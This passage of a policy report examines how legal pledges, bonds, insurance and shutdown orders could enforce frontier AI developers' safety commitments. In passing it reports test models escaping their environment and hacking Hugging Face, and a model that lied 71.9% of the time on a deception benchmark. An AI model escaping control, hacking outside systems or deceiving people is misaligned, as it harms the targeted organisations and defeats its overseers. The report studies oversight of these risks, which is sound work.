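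What a developer must report depends on how the law defines an incident. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.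 A court could apply that definition more easily than a test of how dangerous the incident was.

A promise to protect weights is harder to check, because a thief has good reason to hide the theft and the developer may never notice it. The state could instead make the developer promise to pass a yearly inspection against a named security standard. An inspector can report a failure before anyone steals the weights.

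A promise to keep risk below a threshold is the hardest to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

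Replacing those words with numbers helps only if someone can measure the quantity precisely. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

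One uncertainty was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version conceded that it might plausibly be more than two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In a wider assessment published alongside the review, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). If a developer owed $8.3 billion once such a figure reached two, no court could say with confidence whether the money was due.

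A promise to pause has the same weakness, because the duty to pause usually begins when a model crosses a risk threshold. A cloud supplier may be able to tell that training has continued, but not whether the model has crossed that threshold.

### Two draft conditions

A workable condition would make the developer file something with the court before it acts:

> The developer owes the full sum if it gives anyone outside the company access to a model before filing a report on that model with the court. An evaluator named in this bond must sign the report, identify the model by the hash of its weights, and give the results of every test in the schedule.

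A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the weights changes the code, so filing a report on one model and releasing another would create a mismatch. The evaluator would need enough access to confirm that the public is using the model with that code. The schedule would also have to exempt small updates, such as those that raise the score on a named benchmark by less than a fixed amount, so that the developer would not owe a new report for every minor correction.

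The court would need only the release date and its own file to detect a breach. But this condition would not have covered the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. To cover that danger, the bond would also have to require a similar filing before the developer lets a powerful model act autonomously inside the company. Outsiders would find that duty much harder to check, because they can see a release but not an internal test.

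The following condition is broader but would probably fail:

> The developer owes the full sum if it releases a model that poses an unacceptable risk, or does not pause development where appropriate.

It covers more of what the public cares about, but the state would have to prove how dangerous a model was, often before it had hurt anyone, and the developer would have the best evidence and the best-informed experts. A careful court would rarely find a breach, while a less careful one might impose an enormous debt on a developer that had made a reasonable judgement. The developer could also argue, as the hunt protesters in *Hashman* did about "good behaviour", that the wording did not tell it what to avoid.

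### How four real disputes would have ended

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies. Gallagher describes its findings on four companies and their replies. None had pledged money, but their disputes show how a court might have handled a pledge.

xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether it will contradict them under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

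xAI would probably have forfeited a pledge that used this limit as its condition. The state could have relied on xAI's own published score, and the limit as Gallagher describes it had no exception for coding models. A bond that applied to "any model" would have left little to argue about.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. The improvement may be real, but a developer that runs its own test and owes billions at 51% has a strong motive to train the model for the test, or to repeat it until the score falls. An independent evaluator should therefore run the test and keep some of the questions secret.

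In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

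The parties agreed on the classification, so a court would have had to decide only what the text meant. The outcome is uncertain, but OpenAI would have had an advantage because courts tend to read penalties narrowly. If the state had copied the sentence into a bond, it would have been claiming billions of dollars based on unclear wording. A bond could avoid the measurement problem by treating a model as capable of long-range autonomy until an evaluator shows that it is not, so that OpenAI would not benefit from the lack of a good test.

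On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published any, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model.

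The state could not have proved a breach from this evidence. Part of the higher score may come from the longer reasoning, and the suspicion about the newer model rests on the timing of two releases. The promise, as Gallagher quotes it, was also only to evaluate, so unpublished tests might have satisfied it. The court would have had to take Google's word or order it to hand over its records. The draft condition with a hash would have required Google to file a report on the exact model before the launch. If Google had filed nothing, or had filed a report on Gemini 3 Pro when the public was using another model, an evaluator with access could have established the breach in a day.

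In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". By then Anthropic had published a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher says this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, which left the detailed policy without legal force.

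Anthropic would not have forfeited a pledge to follow "its current framework", because it changed the framework openly. A bond that copied out the original promise would still have applied after the change, and Anthropic would have owed the money if it had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards and carried on training. But a court would have needed to know whether a model had crossed the threshold, and the best evidence would have come from Anthropic. The state could instead make the developer promise not to withdraw the commitment, and anyone could then prove a breach by comparing the two versions.

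A fixed condition can also block changes that would improve a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They point out that outsiders cannot easily distinguish such weakening from reasonable adaptation when companies publish no record of what they changed and why. A bond could let the developer replace a test or threshold if an independent expert confirmed that the new one was at least as strict and a court then approved the change.

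### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside group can read a model's documentation, but it would struggle to find out if a developer skipped an internal test. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared the team to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

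Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work on these terms (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company gave six METR employees equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

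METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, published on 5 November, shows what such access can achieve. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews with its staff and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

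METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

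These terms are reasonable for informing the public but insufficient for a forfeiture. A developer facing an $8.3 billion debt could fairly insist on seeing and challenging the evidence, and a judge could not rely on a conclusion without knowing its basis. Even if the developer may redact the public version, the bond should therefore let the evaluator give the court the full evidence in private, as judges already do with trade secrets.

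Developers also invite outsiders to test particular models. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these groups used their own methods to assess abilities such as deception, offensive hacking and working alone on long tasks. These tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but a group invited to study one ability might never learn that OpenAI had skipped a promised test of another. The group may also have tested an earlier version than the one released, so its report would not satisfy the draft condition unless the hashes matched.

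Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff. Anthropic's criteria are that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money, but they do not address friendships.

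METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the July models, which is some evidence of independence, but no money depended on its opinion then. The pressure would be much greater if its signature could cost a friend's employer $8.3 billion. A pledge could solve the problem of authority more easily, by making the evaluators' continued access part of the condition. If the developer locked them out, they could tell the court the same day.

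### California's verifiers and auditors

Two Californian laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 could eventually provide evaluators that the company did not choose to invite. SB 813 creates a status for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An organisation may charge a market rate to the company it assesses but may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

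The law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme voluntary. The organisations must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but the law does not require them to report a developer's breach. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that a developer had such an audit is relevant but not conclusive.

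The companion law, AB 1405, covers audits that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may do these audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for twelve months afterwards. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

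A legislature could choose the evaluators named in a bond from these two lists. It would probably have to wait for them, although Governor of California notes that Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track both laws. A developer that gave a pledge in 2027 would have to name its evaluators in the bond itself.

Better auditors cannot make up for a weak promise. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would easily pass an audit against the thin document it wrote for SB 53. The bond therefore has to set the standard that the auditor applies.

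### Employees who report a breach

Staff know when they have quietly cancelled a test, but an evaluator may not. SB 53 protects some staff from retaliation if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The act's special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a colleague alter a test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A statute on pledges should protect anyone who works for the developer, including contractors, and should cover reports of a breach of the bond.

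The state could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. A far smaller share would be enough here. In the running example, the state would collect $6.7 billion, and a thousandth of that is $6.7 million. If rewards and protection raised the chance of a forfeiture from 30% to 50%, the pledge could fall from $8.3 billion to $5 billion with the same deterrent effect.

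Large rewards also tempt people to exaggerate, or to wait for a breach instead of preventing one. The state could reduce both temptations by paying only for evidence that the court accepts, and by paying more to someone who raised the problem before the release.

### Who decides

Under present frameworks, the developer usually judges whether it has kept its promise. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex before OpenAI released the model. A recognizance would give the decision to a court, but judges have little experience of AI tests, which a regulator or a panel of engineers would understand better.

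A court is still the safest choice for the final decision, because a regulator could use the threat of forfeiture to control developers, as Henry VII used debts to control his nobles. An American federal agency might also lack the power to decide alone. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties. A developer facing a penalty from a federal agency could make a similar argument.

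The procedure could borrow English magistrates' distinction between a missed hearing and bad behaviour. If the court's file contained no report by the time of the release, the court would declare the forfeiture and summon the developer and its surety to give a reason for not paying. The developer would have to prove any excuse, which is fair because it holds most of the evidence. If the state instead alleged that a report was false or covered the wrong model, it would have to make a complaint and prove the allegation. The court could appoint its own technical expert for that hearing.

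Repeatable tests would help the expert. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If the evaluator keeps the model version, questions and settings, another laboratory can rerun a disputed test, so the judge doesn't have to choose between two experts' recollections.

This procedure gives the evaluator considerable power, because a refusal to sign could block a release or cost the developer billions. The bond should name several evaluators and let the developer ask the court for a quick ruling if one of them refuses to sign without good reason. It should also require the evaluator to sign once the tests are complete, even if the results are bad. The bond could separately set a fixed limit, like xAI's, to determine whether a bad result should stop the release.

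### More reasons to hide

A large pledge could make developers more secretive. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack without a legal duty, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. xAI released a model that scored above the company's own limit, when the main consequence was embarrassment. These companies might have behaved differently if disclosure had led to a debt of $8.3 billion.

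Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the promise to pause created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But the pressure came from the downsides of a pause, and a pledge would add a penalty to them.

One reply is to penalise the failure to report bad news instead of the bad news itself. A developer would owe nothing if a model escaped or did badly on a test, but would owe the full sum if it did not report the escape or file the result. Honest reporting would then always be cheaper as far as the pledge was concerned. This does not make honesty cheaper for a developer that has already broken its promise. In the running example, staying quiet about a skipped test costs the developer $2 billion on average, while confessing costs about $6.7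 billion.

The bond could therefore reduce the debt of a developer that confesses before anyone else finds the breach. If such a developer owed $2.5 billion instead of $8.3 billion, it would pay about $2 billion for certain after the same reduction by the court, as much as it would lose on average by staying quiet. Skipping the test was worth $2 billion to the developer, so it would also have gained nothing overall. Developers could profit by skipping tests and confessing if the reduced debt were much lower, and would do better to stay silent if it were higher. The legislature could make confession clearly attractive by raising the full sum to $10 billion, so that silence would cost $2.4 billion on average.

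These figures depend on the legislature knowing the developer's gain from a breach and its chance of being caught. A developer that thinks it will never be caught will not confess if the penalty for a confessed breach is large enough to deter the breach. The main protection against such a developer is an on-site evaluator or an employee with a reason to report the breach.

### Vaguer promises

Developers could also respond by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Even though SB 53's fines are small, Anthropic wrote a thinner document for legal purposes than the policy it had published voluntarily. A developer facing a possible $8.3 billion penalty would have a much stronger motive to remove every definite commitment.

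The obvious answer is for the state to write the condition and bar developers that will not sign it from releasing models. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher cites, raises the common objection that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set standards. That is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but a weaker objection to a law that requires a signed report and lets a body of experts update the list of tests. Gallagher compares this to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board.

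The state and the experts could take the first conditions from commitments that at least one developer has already made, which would make it harder for the others to call them impossible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

Developers might still make the rest of their frameworks vaguer, for fear that a court would use them to interpret the bond. The statute could prevent this by keeping the bond separate from the framework. The bond would contain a short list of checkable promises, and only breaking one of those would forfeit the pledged sum. Developers could then set ambitious goals in their frameworks without risking that sum. They could also drop those goals without forfeiting it, so the public would still depend on reputation and ordinary fines to enforce any promise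 that a court cannot easily check.

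## Alternatives that use deposits, insurance or orders to stop

A legislature could back developers' promises with a cash deposit instead of an unfunded pledge. Two proposals from 2026 would have investors put up money to pay for AI accidents, and others would make developers buy insurance against catastrophes. Lawmakers have also proposed letting governments order a developer to withdraw a model or shut it down.

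| Instrument | Trigger | Who holds the money beforehand | Who watches | Compared with an unfunded pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfunded pledge with a surety | A broken promise | Nobody | The surety and an evaluator | – |
| Cash deposit | A broken promise | The state | An evaluator | Payment is certain, but the money sits idle |
| AI risk bond | A harmful event that the developer defines | An escrow account, with investors' money | Auditors and investors | Payment is certain, but the developer does not lose the money |
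| AI catastrophe bond | A very large accident | A separate company, with investors' money | Assessors who score safety | The same, but a poor score raises the developer's costs |
| Compulsory insurance | Harm for which the developer is liable | The insurer | The insurer | Victims get paid, but a harmless breach costs nothing directly |
| Order to stop | Usually an imminent danger | Nobody | The regulator | It works on a developer with no money, but officials must be willing to use it |

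### Paying for harm or for a broken promise

Insurance and the two kinds of bond pay out when an AI system causes harm, whereas a recognizance falls due when the developer breaks its promise, even if nobody gets hurt. This difference affects how much a guarantor cares about a single skipped test.

In the running example, skipping a test is worth $2 billion to the developer and adds three percentage points to the chance of a $100 billion disaster. An insurer that covers the first $2 billion of such a disaster would expect to lose an extra $60 million if the developer skipped the test. A surety that had to cover whatever the developer could not pay of an $8.3 billion pledge would expect to lose about $1.3 billion. The surety could therefore justify spending over twenty times as much as the insurer to make sure the developer runs the test.

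Making developers pay for harm also means that the money can go to victims, and it gives insurers a reason to encourage any precaution that works, including ones nobody thought to put in a promise. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, criticises laws that would shield certified developers from lawsuits, because a developer would then do only what earned the certificate. A developer that had given a recognizance might similarly run the listed tests and ignore a danger those tests missed.

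Weil, a law professor, also suggests a middle course in which courts could respond to a near miss with punitive damages large enough to make the developer pay for the risk of the catastrophe it almost caused. This would penalise some reckless conduct before a catastrophe happened, but normally only after somebody had been injured and sued.

### Investors who pay for AI accidents

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) adapts the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sells a bond to investors, whose money goes into escrow. If the AI system causes an event described in the bond, some or all of the money compensates the victims. Otherwise, the investors get their money back with a return that reflects the risk they took.

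The pricing model has an investor choose between a safe asset, which returns r for each dollar invested, and the AI bond, which returns R unless a payout wipes out the principal. Let π be the chance of a payout, as the investor sees it, and let a measure how much the investor dislikes risk. Investors move their money until the two assets are equally attractive, which happens when

(1 − π)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

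The bond therefore has to return more than the safe asset, and the gap grows with π. Once π reaches e^(−ar), no return is high enough and nobody buys the bond.

Investors estimate π from a bell-shaped curve of the system's possible effects, from very harmful to very beneficial. A payout follows if the effect is worse than a set threshold. In the model, a developer pays investors less if it improves the average effect they expect. If that average is better than the threshold, the developer also pays less when it narrows the curve, for instance by disclosing more about how the system works. If the average is worse than the threshold, narrowing the curve makes the developer pay more, but Papyshev and colleagues think people would probably ban or boycott such a system.

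This incentive can be weak. If r is 1.04 and a is 1, both invented figures, investors would want a return of about 7.8% if the chance of a payout was 2%, and about 5.9% if it was 1%. Halving the risk would save a developer with an $8.3 billion bond roughly $160 million a year, far less than the $2 billion it could gain by skipping the test.

If a developer causes a disaster, the bond's investors lose the principal. The developer pays only when it next tries to sell a bond, through a higher cost of capital, whereas a developer that breaks a pledge owes the money itself. But escrow solves the pledge's biggest practical problem, because the money remains available even if the developer goes bankrupt.

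Papyshev and colleagues let each developer define its own trigger because they think outsiders cannot foresee every way an AI system might go wrong and a fixed list would soon be out of date. They expect investors to demand a higher return if the trigger is too narrow or too lenient, but their own model implies the reverse, because investors lose money when a payout occurs. A trigger that almost nothing can set off makes the bond safer for investors and cheaper for the developer. Investors might worry about a vague trigger, but they would have no reason to object to a precise one that is useless for safety. The state would have to set a minimum standard for triggers, just as it would have to write the condition of a recognizance.

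Developers would also pay the auditors who rate their risk management. To limit this conflict of interest, Papyshev and colleagues suggest that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation from an approved list, that auditors not sell consulting to the developers they audit, and that an oversight board recheck a random sample of reports. These rules would work equally well for the evaluators named in a recognizance.

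AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Daniel Reti, proposes a similar instrument for larger disasters. According to his profile page, AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*, he runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Under his scheme, a separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium.

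Reti sees a trade-off between speed and accuracy in choosing what triggers a payout. Basing it on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system autonomously gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quicker, but it is hard to find one that reliably indicates a catastrophe. He suggests that such an event could move the money into escrow until a court confirmed who was liable.

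Independent assessors would score each developer's safety practices on a Catastrophic Risk Index, and developers with poor scores would pay a higher coupon on the bond. This would put pressure on developers to adopt safety standards. A developer that dropped a safeguard could pay more even if no accident followed, which makes this part of the scheme similar to a penalty for breach. Regulators could also make issuing the bond a condition of a licence, so that developers could not avoid assessment by refusing to issue the bond.

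The sums are small, though. Reti estimates that the coupon would be 10% to 14% of the money at risk. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, investors would put up $350 million to $500 million in total. At the 10% rate, each developer would have $100 million of cover. If a bad score raised its coupon to 14%, it would pay an extra $4 million a year. The developer would need $50 billion of cover for that increase to cancel a $2 billion gain within a year. Reti thinks the whole market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

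### Compulsory insurance and a developers' mutual

Trout wants to make insurance compulsory, but only for the few developers at the frontier and only for named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating. The policy could not exclude the disasters that insurers usually leave out, and a developer could not use its own captive insurer to meet the requirement.

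He contrasts this with a mandate that would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for the new business, set rough prices and wait to see what claims came in. That can work for frequent small accidents, but an insurer cannot learn about a rare catastrophe by waiting for claims.

Ordinary insurers probably would not sell the larger policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that sum, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool, which would charge more.

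A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because its rivals would also benefit. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds that no single member would control the mutual's board. But all the mutual's members would benefit from easy standards. Trout's longer paper acknowledges a similar problem with a monopoly insurer, which can reduce claims by keeping the industry norm of care low if developers are liable only when they fall below it. He would make developers liable for certain catastrophes regardless of fault.

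Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would benefit from a larger market. He says that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reaches a similar conclusion about catastrophes. It forecasts that insurers could cover billions of dollars of losses from AI agents by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but that the most extreme risks will need special arrangements, possibly including a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees.

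### The record of cyber insurance

The main objection to this plan is that a similar one has already failed. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how the US government hoped in 2012 that insurers would find out which computer defences worked and charge less to customers who used them. The cyber insurance market grew, but customers' security hardly improved.

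Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers had little data. They mostly judged a customer's security by sending long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it required a second proof of identity at login, even if some of its old accounts lacked it. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on revenue and industry, so customers saved little by improving their defences. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, surprised insurers. Many customers' premiums doubled or tripled, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

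Insurers can also reduce their losses without making anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which defences a company had in place during an attack, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. They expect AI insurers to face the same problems, with even less agreement about which safeguards work.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some defences that every customer must have. AI risk is also easier to assess than early nuclear risk was, because testers can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails. Even a crude premium based on a developer's size and how widely it deploys its models would make rapid expansion more expensive, which could slow a reckless race.

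Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence is still a strong answer to that last point. If two developers of the same size pay the same premium, neither saves money by running an extra test. Trout is more convincing when he argues that an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that has not taken a required precaution. The insurer does not need to know exactly how much the precaution reduces the risk. In cyber insurance, companies could go to a less demanding insurer, but under Trout's mandate developers would probably have only one to choose from.

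A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt even a strict insurer. Weil points out that the insurer has no more at stake in losses beyond that point than a paid auditor does. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, while the government monitored the most extreme risks.

Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules set in advance, such as duties to report harm and to carry out tests and audits. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's system. Both would help insurers, but a surety for a recognizance could manage with less accident data, because it has to predict whether the developer will keep a specific promise. The surety would still need to inspect the developer's work, because a questionnaire could miss a skipped test as easily as an unprotected account.

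### Orders to stop

In bail law, the alternative to a pledge is custody. The nearest equivalent for a developer is an order to withdraw a model, or to stop releasing new ones until it complies. Such an order works no matter how little money the developer has, and it can directly remove what the developer gained by not complying. If skipping a test let a developer release a model three months early, a three-month suspension would remove much of that head start.

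Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although it prefers to begin with technical talks. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that a provider can offer commitments in these talks to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the commitments legally binding and declare that it need not take further action. As with a recognizance, the developer volunteers a promise and a public authority enforces it, but there is no surety and no sum fixed in advance. Christoph also warns that the AI Office has too few staff for its task.

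American proposals focus on emergencies. In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors cited the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and that the power would cover systems capable of "catastrophic harm".

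Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Skipping a test would rarely meet that standard, because the test might have been the only way to find out how dangerous the model was.

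California's proposed shutdown power is also for emergencies. In November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warned that the Californian and federal proposals, none of them yet law, did not define their triggers. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have not made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off or when it would be justified. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and could threaten constitutionally protected speech.

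These objections apply less strongly to an order triggered by a missing document. If a developer has not filed a model's test report with the court, a judge can suspend the model's release without deciding how dangerous it is, and lift the suspension when the report arrives. The order would still come too late if the developer had already published the model's weights. Officials might also hesitate to cut off a model that hospitals or banks relied on, as Wyoming hesitated to close Alpha's coal mines.

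### A combined design

A legislature could combine the most useful parts of these instruments. The design below is this report's own, and its figures are illustrative.

As drafted earlier, the condition would require the developer to file an independent evaluator's signed report with a court before giving outsiders access to a model, and the report must cover that exact model. Developers could not release frontier models without giving the pledge. The court would assign the evaluator in rotation from an approved list, at a fixed fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the kind of work required, in which outside auditors check developers' claims through secure access to non-public information. If the developer released a model without a report, the court would declare the pledge forfeited and suspend the model until the report arrived.

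The clear trigger would do more than any financial arrangement to make the pledge affordable. The $8.3 billion figure assumed a 30% chance that a breach would lead to a forfeiture. A release without a filed report is much easier to prove. If that raises the chance to 90%, and courts still reduce the debt by a fifth, the developer would need only about $2.8 billion of its own at stake to deter a breach worth $2 billion.

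| Part of the pledge | Amount | Who finally bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | $0.5 billion | The developer |
| Guaranteed sum that the surety can recover | $2.3 billion | The developer, if it can pay |
| Guaranteed sum that the surety cannot recover | $0.5 billion | The surety |
| Total due on breach | $3.3 billion | |

If the court reduced each part by a fifth, the developer's expected loss from a breach would be about $2 billion and the surety's about $360 million. The surety would have good reason to check that the report was on its way. The deposit would cost the developer about $50 million a year at the earlier 10% cost of capital. The state could spend the deposit first on investigating the breach and testing the model.

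A mutual owned by AI developers could be the surety, since it would have the expertise to interpret the test results. An insurer or bank from outside the AI industry should carry part of the guarantee. A surety that reported a breach before the state found it would owe less.

A developer could still file a false report. If the chance of forfeiture for filing one were only 30%, the developer's $2.8 billion stake would deter a false report only if the report was worth less than about $670 million to the developer. The legislature could set a larger sum for fraud, but sureties would be reluctant to guarantee it.

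The design would also fail if the reward for being first were large enough. If skipping the test were worth $25 billion, the developer would need about $35 billion at stake, even with a 90% chance of forfeiture. The design would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

The design also would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model after running every test and filing an honest report. If the model then hurt people, they would receive nothing from the pledge because the developer had kept its promise. Compulsory insurance would still be needed to compensate them.
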